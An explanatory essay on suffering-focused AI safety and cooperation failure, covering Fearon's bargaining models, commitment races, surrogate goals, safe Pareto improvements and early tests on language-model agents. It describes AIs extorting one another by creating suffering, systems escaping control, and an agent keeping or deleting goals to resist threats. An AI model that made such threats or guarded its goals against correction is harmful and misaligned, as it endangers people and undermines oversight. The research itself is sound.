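Gloor had proposed a practical approach a few months earlier in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), and credited Tomasik with its central idea. A utopia requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, choose good values, specify them correctly and avoid many unexpected failures. Gloor thought it might be much easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to get everything right. He called a measure "fail-safe" if it would reduce suffering if people lost control of an AI. The original subtitle suggested that such measures "might be our top intervention", but in a later version Gloor says only that he is in favour of them.

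One of Gloor's proposals was a backup goal, a simple and unambitious aim that an AI would switch to if its main goal failed certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and designers would have to make sure the switch happened at the right time. Another was a dummy goal for early experiments, which would be easy to program and useful for testing general intelligence, but fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. Gloor presented both as ideas for research and did not provide a working design for either.

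Gloor also suggested that an AI with modest goals might cause more suffering than one with unlimited goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to spend almost everything on paperclips, while one that only wants to protect a single paperclip could devote far more resources to scientific simulations or robot workers, some of which might be able to suffer. But he noted that the second AI might also be easier to compromise with, so its effect could depend on which other agents it met.

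Most of his scenarios involve one AI that has already won. Conflict appears mainly as a possible war between AIs from different civilisations that meet in space. The early work on worst cases was therefore partly open to criticism for neglecting worlds with many agents, even though it was written by members of the group that later specialised in conflict.

### Why conflict matters more when suffering is the measure

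Someone who ranks outcomes by extinction has little reason to care what AIs do to each other after humans are gone. Someone who ranks them by suffering may care a great deal. Suppose there are only three possible futures, with the following invented numbers:

| Future | Probability | Suffering | Probability × suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| One AI causes extinction | 49% | 10 | 4.9 |
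| AIs cause extinction and carry out threats against each other | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The conflict has only a 1% chance but accounts for about 65% of expected suffering. If the AIs could avoid it, so that this 1% became extinction without conflict, expected suffering would fall by 9.9, while the chance of extinction would stay at 50%. Moving 10 percentage points from extinction without conflict to flourishing would lower the chance of extinction to 40% but reduce expected suffering by only 0.9.

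The result depends on the probability of conflict. If that probability were 0.01%, preventing conflict would reduce expected suffering by only about 0.1. The case for prioritizing conflict therefore depends on both a particular ethical ranking and the belief that very bad conflicts are likely enough to matter.

Conflict may be unusually bad because, unlike indifference, it can involve threats. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls suffering from side effects "incidental" and suffering from intentional harm "agential". Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* gives the historical example of conquerors who promised to spare civilians from torture if they surrendered. Gloor listed conflict as one of several historical causes of large-scale suffering, alongside indifference, which requires only one powerful agent.

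According to the Future of Life Institute, Kaj Sotala worked for MIRI before joining the Foundational Research Institute. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), he and Gloor brought these concerns together. They discussed how competition could force people either to give up what they value or to lose to rivals who do. For example, if anxious digital workers were more productive than happy ones, competition could fill the world with anxious workers even if nobody wanted that. They also described an AI that creates suffering minds to extort another agent that cares about them.

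Sotala and Gloor's preferred protection was a superintelligence that shares human values and becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. They favoured a single winner partly because of what might happen in worlds with several powerful agents. Such a singleton could prevent both destructive competition and extortion by rivals on Earth. But a singleton with the wrong values could cause suffering on the same scale, and nobody would be able to stop it.

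They also found that giving an AI a backup goal of reducing suffering helps when it is the only AI but could provoke threats in a multipolar world. Other superintelligences could create suffering to make it do what they wanted. Sotala and Gloor discussed Yudkowsky's proposal to build an AI without a full description of human values, which would make it harder for an error or someone trying to extort the AI to produce the outcomes people fear most. Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018, would instead redirect threats towards something harmless.

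## Why capable agents might fail to reach a deal

Fighting over a resource causes losses on both sides, which two rivals could avoid by dividing the resource in line with their chances of winning. For the political scientist James Fearon, the central puzzle about war was why rivals fight anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he looked for reasons two sides might fight even if both weigh the losses and gains correctly. The Center on Long-Term Risk later applied his answers to AI systems.

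### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The first side would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the first side and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any split that gives the first side between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. Here it is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs.

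Saying that one side expected to gain from a war therefore doesn't fully explain it. The first side expects to gain 50 by fighting, but it could get 60 from a deal. Fearon makes the same objection to the view that wars happen because no world government prevents them. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they pass up a settlement that would leave both sides better off.

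The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because the parties can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible.

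The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the first side puts its chance of winning at 0.8, but the second side puts the first side's chance at 0.4. The first side now wants at least 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and the second wants at least 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Together they want at least 120 out of 100, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, the range disappears whenever the first side's estimate of its own chance exceeds the second side's estimate of it by more than 0.2.

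### An agenda on cooperation failure

Jesse Clifton built on this literature in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk finished in 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton uses "cooperation failure" to mean a potentially catastrophic waste of value in interactions between actors who have such AI. Examples are destructive conflict, coercion, and long-lasting versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

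These actors need not be utility maximisers. Clifton included people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, and warned that some AI systems might be better described as networks of rules of thumb than by a utility function. He also considered whether a world with one dominant actor would be safer. International relations scholars have no simple answer about which distribution of power is safest, though a world with one dominant actor would at first sight have less conflict.

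The agenda's preface lists three sources of s-risk: malevolence, accident and conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to focus on conflict because it thought s-risks from conflict were among the most important, tractable and neglected. A commentator reviewing the agenda for an AI alignment newsletter agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to very large amounts of deliberate suffering. But he recommended the work mainly to people who consider s-risks far worse than extinction. He thought others would achieve more by working on the risk that AI systems will not care about people, which seemed more likely and easier to address by technical means.

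Clifton proposed research on three main technical topics:

- Credibility: how promises and threats change when AI systems can modify themselves, build successors and inspect each other's workings.
- Peaceful bargaining mechanisms: strategies that avoid destructive conflict and that every party prefers to strategies that lead to it. Surrogate goals are one candidate.
- Learning systems: whether agents trained with current methods cooperate, and whether developers could agree on how their agents should behave and punish departures from the agreement.

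### Private information

Fearon adopts John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win. If their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other does not. Fearon also allows that two analysts might read the same evidence differently because the world is too complex for them. Greater intelligence should reduce that kind of disagreement, but it does not give an agent access to its rival's secrets.

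Both sides could avoid a fight by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 100, and both agree that the first side would win a fight with probability 0.6. Fighting would cost the first side 10, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. The second side's cost is 30 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, and only the second side knows which. The first side makes a single demand. If it demands 70, the second side accepts at either cost. If it demands 90, the second side accepts when its cost is 30 and fights when its cost is 10. The higher demand gives the first side an expected 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is more than 70, so it demands 90 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

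The second side could announce that its cost is low. But it would say the same if its cost were high, since the announcement, if believed, would lower the demand from 90 to 70. The first side therefore learns nothing from it. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

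A side can make its warning more believable by taking a step that would be too expensive or dangerous for a bluffer, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can increase the risk of war. Evidence of strength can also help an enemy. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain why its chances were so good without giving away its plans.

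### Disclosure with conditions attached

AI systems might be able to prove what they know by opening their code or records to inspection. If inspection is reliable, parties often disclose private information voluntarily, through a process economists call unravelling. The strongest party reveals its strength, then the next strongest does so to avoid looking weaker than it is, and so on until others take silence as a sign of weakness.

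*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which two countries might fail to reach a deal. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a vulnerable site in one of two places, and country 1 does not know which. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack without knowing where the site is. Inspectors who assessed country 2's army would also find the site.

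In an invented example of this result, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each country 10. Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, so its expected payoff from war is 10 if weak and 50 if strong. Country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that country 2 is strong. Its best offer is 10, which a weak country 2 would accept, while a strong one would go to war instead. Country 1's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84. Offering 50 would avoid war but leave country 1 with 50.

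A strong country 2 rejects the offer and fights rather than reveal its secret. If it let the inspectors in, it would get an offer of 50, but if country 1 then attacked the site and did 20 worth of damage, country 2 would end up with 30, which is less than it would get by going to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each party make disclosure depend on the other's commitments. Country 2's program reveals its information only if country 1's program commits to leave the site alone and to offer 60 to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one. Country 1 then expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85, slightly more than before, and a strong country 2 gets 60 instead of 50.

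DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives each player at least what they could get while the others punish them and keep their own information secret. The basic version has the same weakness as CliqueBot, because it requires particular commitment devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also write programs that extend Oesterheld's simulation method, and prove that no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to another program.

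The paper presents this as an upper limit on what transparency could achieve, and says current systems lack these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their source code, and that their commitments might be incompatible in practice. The proof also assumes that the players start with the same probabilities for each other's secrets. The Center on Long-Term Risk has warned that even highly intelligent agents might not start with the same probabilities, because the available evidence can fit many different models of another agent, especially one with a reason to hide what it is like.

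### Deals that one side would later break

Two sides can agree about everything and still fight if one of them cannot be trusted to keep the deal. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on. Each side loses 10 by fighting. One side is growing stronger and would win with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 next year.

War now is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising power and 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining one. Both would prefer a deal that gives the rising power 30 each year and the declining power 70, for totals of 60 and 140 over the two years. But next year war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the declining power, so the rising power could demand 90 of that year's 100 and get it. Even if the declining power received all 100 this year, it could expect no more than 110 in total, which is less than the 130 it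 expects from war, so it attacks now.

Greater intelligence does not help here, since both sides already understand the situation perfectly. Fearon emphasises that the declining power fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear an attack. The same problem could arise between two AI developers if one expected the other's systems to pull far ahead. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power are common to several kinds of commitment problem, and fast AI progress could produce such shifts.

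A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. In the original example, suppose the first side would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if the second side did. The first side then needs at least 65 to give up a surprise attack and the second needs at least 45, so again no split satisfies both. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages this large were rare between states and that smaller ones mattered mainly because they narrow the bargaining range.

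Programs that can read each other's code could solve both problems if the code bound their future behaviour. The rising power's program could commit to taking only 30 next year, and the declining power could check the commitment. But the declining power would need assurance that its rival could not rewrite or replace the program. If the rising power cannot give that assurance, it might do better to hand over some of the sources of its strength, as Fearon suggests states have sometimes done.

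### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents that can share information and keep promises still have to choose a deal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when agents trained separately by different developers have to make that choice.

In one game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A reasonable developer could favour any of three outcomes: Bach, which gives the highest total; Stravinsky, which is best for the worse-off player; or a shared coin toss between them, which maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs, as Nash's rule requires.

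The other new game takes place on a grid where coins appear. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one player benefits from it more than the other. Only the player of the same colour can collect a disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the players always go for cooperation coins. Under a rule based on both total reward and equality, the player who benefits less can occasionally take a disagreement coin.

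Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. The second, a version of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish an opponent that departs from it. They tested agents with partners from the same training run and with partners from separate runs. For comparison, they also used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an earlier coin game, which both have one obvious way to cooperate.

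In the two comparison games, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two new games, separately trained agents that maximised the same measure of welfare did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that maximised different measures did much worse. The tit-for-tat agents sometimes treated a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. When such an agent notices that its opponent is following another measure in the set, it picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of its measures would explain. The table lists average scores for tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. A score of 0 is a complete failure to cooperate, and 1 is the best result by at least one of the measures. The row and column agents play different roles.

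| | Total reward | Total reward with a penalty for inequality | Either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total reward with a penalty for inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either measure | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score fell to 0.12 in only one of the two pairings with different measures. In the other it was 0.92, probably because the player who wanted more equality was the one who could grant it. Where cooperation had failed, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

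An agent that accepts either measure is at a disadvantage against one that insists on its favourite, because they end up using the insistent agent's favourite. Stastny and colleagues also prove that this cannot be avoided entirely. If two agents each stick to their part of a different equilibrium, each gets at most what it would get in whichever of the two equilibria is worse for it. In the concert game, the limit is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. An agent that reliably does better than this against opponents with other ideas of fairness is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so opponents can exploit it.

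Greater intelligence would help an agent recognise an honest disagreement, but it would not show which standard is correct. Transparency would also help the agent recognise one, but it would let a stubborn opponent see how much the agent is willing to concede. The experiments made the problem easier in some respects, since all the agents knew each other's rewards and had only two measures to choose from.

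The Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that developers could agree beforehand on the standards their agents will use in bargaining. It also proposed collaborative game specification, in which the agents agree on a formal model of their situation, including the probabilities, and then use it to bargain. A shared model could prevent one side from misjudging a threat, but the center acknowledged that it would not stop the agents from making incompatible commitments.

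### Races to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 each. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could get into races of this kind. He was concerned with agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent does not care whether somebody deliberately made its options bad. If the other driver has no steering wheel, the agent swerves, because it loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. Others can therefore benefit by committing before it does.

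Suppose each driver has one moment in which to commit and can't see whether the other has committed. If the other commits with probability *r*, committing is worth (1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 1 − 11*r*. Waiting is worth −*r*, because a driver who waits loses 1 if the other has committed and otherwise gets 0, assuming both then swerve. Committing is better if *r* is below 0.1. If each driver thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing, both will commit and crash.

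An AI clever enough to be dangerous might still fall into this trap, because the advantage goes to whoever commits first and careful thought takes time. An agent that works out what its rival has committed to also gives itself a reason to yield. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit early, before they learn much about the other side, when mistakes are most likely. Skill at ordinary planning might not carry over to this problem, and people could make a bad commitment on an AI's behalf before it was able to judge for itself.

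Transparency can make matters better or worse. Clifton's agenda points out that a country under close observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, so its rivals could respond before it was finished. But transparency can also make commitments more tempting, since a driver in a game of chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it.

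An agent could also refuse to reward commitments meant to exploit it, as agents using Yudkowsky's bargaining method do with unfair demands. If everyone expects this refusal, agents have no incentive to race to commit first. But the refusal is itself a commitment, and two agents with different ideas of fairness could each see the other's refusal as an attempt at exploitation.

### Whether the problem can wait

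The Center on Long-Term Risk adds two more causes of conflict to those above. Agents may see each other's actions imperfectly and punish a betrayal that never happened. The center's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a warning system falsely reported a nuclear launch. Agents may also lack the motivation to find a deal, or even want to harm each other, and greater intelligence would not remove that desire. In people, a willingness to cause harm may have evolved because it helped them punish rivals, signal resolve or improve their relative position, and some ways of training AI systems together could create similar pressures.

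Many people in AI safety would leave these problems to future AI systems. The center concedes a good deal to them. The ability to cooperate is useful for almost any goal, so superintelligent agents will often find ways to do it, and people with trustworthy AI assistants will be better placed to work on the rest. But it gives several reasons not to postpone everything:

- Alignment could fail early, so that there are never any trustworthy assistants.
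- The first aligned systems would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could lock in bad habits.
- Competition might leave little time to solve the problem once advanced systems exist.

These are good reasons to do some of the work now, but they do not show that it is worth more than work on alignment. The center itself noted that preventing conflict between systems that have escaped control might be harder than keeping systems under control. Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni returned to the question in a series of posts in 2022, asking when advanced AI systems would fight and when aligning them with their overseers' intentions would be enough to prevent it.

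The center's priorities have since changed more in emphasis than in substance. It now lists harmful propensities in AI systems alongside cooperation failures, but its earlier overview already included plans to study how AI might come to prefer harming others. Its 2026 agenda, on safe Pareto improvements, is still about what happens when bargaining fails.

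## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Even capable agents may fail to reach a deal, so some researchers have looked for ways to make failure less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten something the principal does not care about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it and published the first account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, on his website in December 2017. Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

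### A harmless target

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore adopts a second goal, preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She now maximises *U* + *V*, where *U* is her original utility function and *V* represents the new goal. If *V* has enough weight, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, because she now wants to prevent that too, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she is still alive. People would find it hard to change their goals like this, so Baumann had AI systems in mind.

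Suppose a company's AI agent controls an asset worth 200 to the company and 200 to a rival. The rival threatens to spend 100 on negative advertising, which would cost the company 500, unless the agent hands over the asset. The agent gives in with probability 0.7, and the rival always carries out its threat if the agent refuses. The company now gives its agent a surrogate goal, so that the agent treats the advertising and the rival burning 100 of its own money as equally bad.

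| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss if the agent gives in | 200 | 200 |
| Company's loss if the agent refuses | 500 | 0 |
| Company's expected loss | 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 500 = 290 | 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 0 = 140 |
| Rival's expected gain | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110 | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110 |

The company still loses the asset 70% of the time, and Baumann acknowledged that surrogate goals do not prevent extortion. They only remove the harm from threats that someone carries out, which is what matters most to a group concerned with s-risks.

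The proposal, like Tomasik's case for compromise, is hard to reconcile with the charge of neglect, because Alice's extra term *V* would be pointless if she were the only agent in the world.

### Responding to both threats alike

The agent has to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it would to the real one. If it gives in with probability *q*, the company's expected loss is 200*q* and the rival's expected gain is 200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 300*q* − 100. At *q* = 0.6, the rival expects to gain only 80, so it goes back to threatening to advertise, and the company's expected loss returns to 290. At *q* = 0.8, the rival expects to gain 140 and the company expects to lose 160.

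The company therefore loses less by giving in too often than by giving in too rarely, at least with this rival. But giving in too often can also attract new threats. Suppose a second rival would have to spend 500 to carry out either threat. At *q* = 0.7, it would lose 10 on average by threatening the company, so it doesn't, but at *q* = 0.75 it would gain 25 on average and so has a reason to make the threat.

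The surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. Baumann chose the platinum sphere because such spheres hardly ever occur naturally. An agent could also care about such a sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat, but the agent would then have to tell threats from ordinary trade offers, which Baumann considered quite difficult. The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals.

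Yudkowsky objected that an agent would not keep a surrogate goal. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect that goal too, either by adopting another surrogate or by deleting the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that she could commit to keeping her new goals, for example by valuing them for their own sake. He added that an agent using updateless decision theory, which picks the best overall policy in advance, would not need to change its goals, because it would take threats against the sphere seriously if that were the best policy for *U*. This answers the objection for that kind of agent. For others, Baumann admitted it was unclear how to make the commitment, since preventing an agent from changing its goals could also block changes it had good reason to make.

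### Convincing the threatener

Surrogate goals work only if threateners believe they are real. If Bob thinks Alice is bluffing, he will threaten to kill her as before. He has some reason for suspicion, because if Alice only pretended to care about the sphere, she could safely ignore threats against it.

Another difficulty is that once an agent really has adopted a surrogate goal, it has a reason to keep the goal secret, because anyone who learns about it can use it to threaten the agent. Baumann suggested announcing the change before making it, or building AI systems with a surrogate goal from the start. A threatener might also be able to check the goal by running an accurate simulation of the agent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the fact.

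Baumann also argued that disbelief leaves Alice no worse off, because she still cares about her life and responds to death threats as she did before. This is true if the agent's response to real threats has not changed, but some ways of persuading threateners to switch do change it.

### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

In the advertising example, the rival gains 110 from either threat, so it has no reason to prefer the harmless one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. If the agent gives in with probability 0.71 when the rival threatens to burn money, the rival gains 113 and has a reason to switch to that threat. The company's expected loss rises only from 140 to 142.

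The agent could instead give in slightly less often to real threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out that this could backfire if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. The threatener would then make a real threat to an agent now more likely to refuse.

A more serious objection is that the principal may not know what each threat would cost the threatener. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considered costs that only the threatener knows, such as damage to its reputation. Suppose the advertising would cost one rival 80 and another 120, while the surrogate threat would require either to burn 100. If the agent gives in to each threat with probability 0.7, the first rival gains 140 − 24 = 116 by threatening to advertise and only 110 from the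 surrogate threat, so it does not switch. The second rival gains 140 − 36 = 104 from the real threat, so it does switch.

To make the first rival indifferent, the agent would have to give in to surrogate threats with probability 0.72. But then the second rival also gains 116, 12 more than it could have without the surrogate goal. Baumann had earlier argued that surrogate goals should leave threats about as attractive as before, because making threats more attractive would encourage extortion, while making them less attractive might lead threateners to punish the agent for adopting the goals. That punishment would target what the agent originally cared about.

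His main answer was to choose a surrogate goal similar enough to the original that the costs of the two threats rise and fall together. The cost of a threat to burn the same amount of money follows changes in the advertising budget, but not changes in the rival's reputation. A surrogate goal can therefore deflect many threats but not all, and the principal may not be able to tell which ones it won't deflect.

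The problem becomes harder when many agents adopt surrogate goals. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each chooses a different surrogate goal. A threat to make the platinum sphere pressures only Alice, while a threat to kill her pressures the whole family, so Bob might prefer the death threat. The family could avoid this by choosing a shared surrogate goal for Alice's survival, but strangers with partly overlapping goals would find it much harder to coordinate.

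### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; journal version 2022). In their setting, each principal has a delegate who plays a game on the principal's behalf. The principals trust their delegates' judgment but cannot predict how the delegates will play.

Let Γ be the original game, and let Γˢ be the game the delegates play under new instructions. The instructions can rule out some actions and tell the delegates to value outcomes differently from their principals. Π(Γ) is the outcome the delegates would reach in Γ, and *u* lists what an outcome is really worth to each principal. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

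*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every principal. The improvement is strict if there is also some chance that at least one principal does better.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's delegate decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. The table lists country 1's payoff first.

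| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with either armed option than with either unarmed option, whatever the other country does. The delegates will therefore arm, and if both also demand the desert, the countries will go to war.

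The countries can instead tell their delegates to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to treat two unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side. The delegates then have the same choices and incentives as between the two armed options, so each should choose the unarmed version of the option they would have chosen with armies.

| What the delegates would have done with armies | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
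|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row under the new instructions, so the countries do not need to know how likely each row is. The new instructions are better for both countries if there is any chance of war, and otherwise make no difference. By contrast, an agreement that both will refrain gives each country 1, which is worse for country 1 if its delegate would otherwise have got the desert and a payoff of 2, so whether country 1 should accept depends on how likely that outcome is.

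A country that disarmed alone could lose 5, so each country must make its instructions depend on the other's. Programs that read each other's code can make their instructions conditional in this way.

The argument relies on two assumptions about the delegates instead of a forecast of what they will do. The first is that they never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that removing such options does not change what they do. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt. A delegate who knows that no harm results when both sides make unarmed demands might make demands more often. If only country 1's delegate did this, country 2 could get 0 where it would otherwise have got 1. The improvement is therefore safe only if the delegates take their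 new instructions as seriously as the original stakes.

Some safe Pareto improvements require only one principal to change its instructions. Surrogate goals can work this way, since the company changes its agent and the rival responds. Finding safe Pareto improvements in large games can be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their two assumptions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to someone who chooses which game other people will play.

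### Principals who do make forecasts

An expected-utility maximiser might reject an improvement that it expects to weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when such agents would accept an improvement. In their main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals, which happens only if both assistants choose the same slot.

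| What the assistants choose | Principal 1's payoff | Principal 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two principals each expect the other's program to give way to a program that always insists on its own slot. Each therefore submits a program that insists. Both forecasts are wrong, so the principals do not meet.

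DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage called renegotiation. Each program first computes what the two original programs would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, such as replacing any missed meeting with slot 3, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have.

A principal loses nothing by adding this renegotiation stage if it is certain that the other side will not punish it for doing so. If the programs do not agree on an improvement, the other program responds as it would have anyway. If they do agree, neither principal is worse off. Each principal therefore always weakly prefers a program that can renegotiate. To conclude that principals will use such a program, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that they choose renegotiation when their expected utility is the same either way.

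But the principals might want different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. To avoid this, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the failure. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if the principals hold certain beliefs, they do at least as well by using sets that guarantee each of them at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them, so each principal gets at least 1.

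Principal 1 can accept outcomes that give principal 2 up to 1 without giving principal 2 a reason to bargain harder, because principal 2 would also get 1 by conceding slot 1. But the set of outcomes principal 1 accepts has to depend on principal 2's program. Suppose the programs would otherwise agree on a lottery worth 1.5 to principal 1 and 0.5 to principal 2. If principal 1 always included slot 3 in its set, the shared rule might pick slot 3 and leave principal 1 with only 1. Principal 1's program should therefore add slot 3 only when the result would otherwise be worse.

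The proof assumes each principal is certain that the other side will not punish a program for being able to renegotiate, and will not respond to these extra outcomes by withdrawing others that it would have accepted. This is a strong assumption, but a principal could still benefit without certainty. Suppose principal 1 thinks that, with probability *s*, the other program will accept slot 1 if principal 1 would reject slot 3, but will accept only slot 3 if principal 1 would accept it. In that case, accepting slot 3 lowers principal 1's payoff by 2. Otherwise, it turns a missed meeting into a payoff of 1. The expected change in utility is (1 − *s*) − 2*s* = 1 − 3*s*, so accepting slot 3 is worthwhile if *s* is below 1/3.

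The guarantee is also limited. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that principals with conflicting interests can still get no more than this minimum. In the scheduling game, the minimum is what each principal would get by conceding completely to the other. That is much better than a war, but still a bad outcome if the other side's demands are terrible.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues carried out what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals, in a paper dated April 2026. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally expensive threat to harm the user. They compared four methods:

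- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step method asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and then respond to the rewritten version. Each step uses a separate conversation, so the model does not see the surrogate threat when it makes its decision.
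- A version of the three-step method uses a model that the researchers fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios for the tests, and people reviewed them twice, correcting most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the money that spreading them would cost. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

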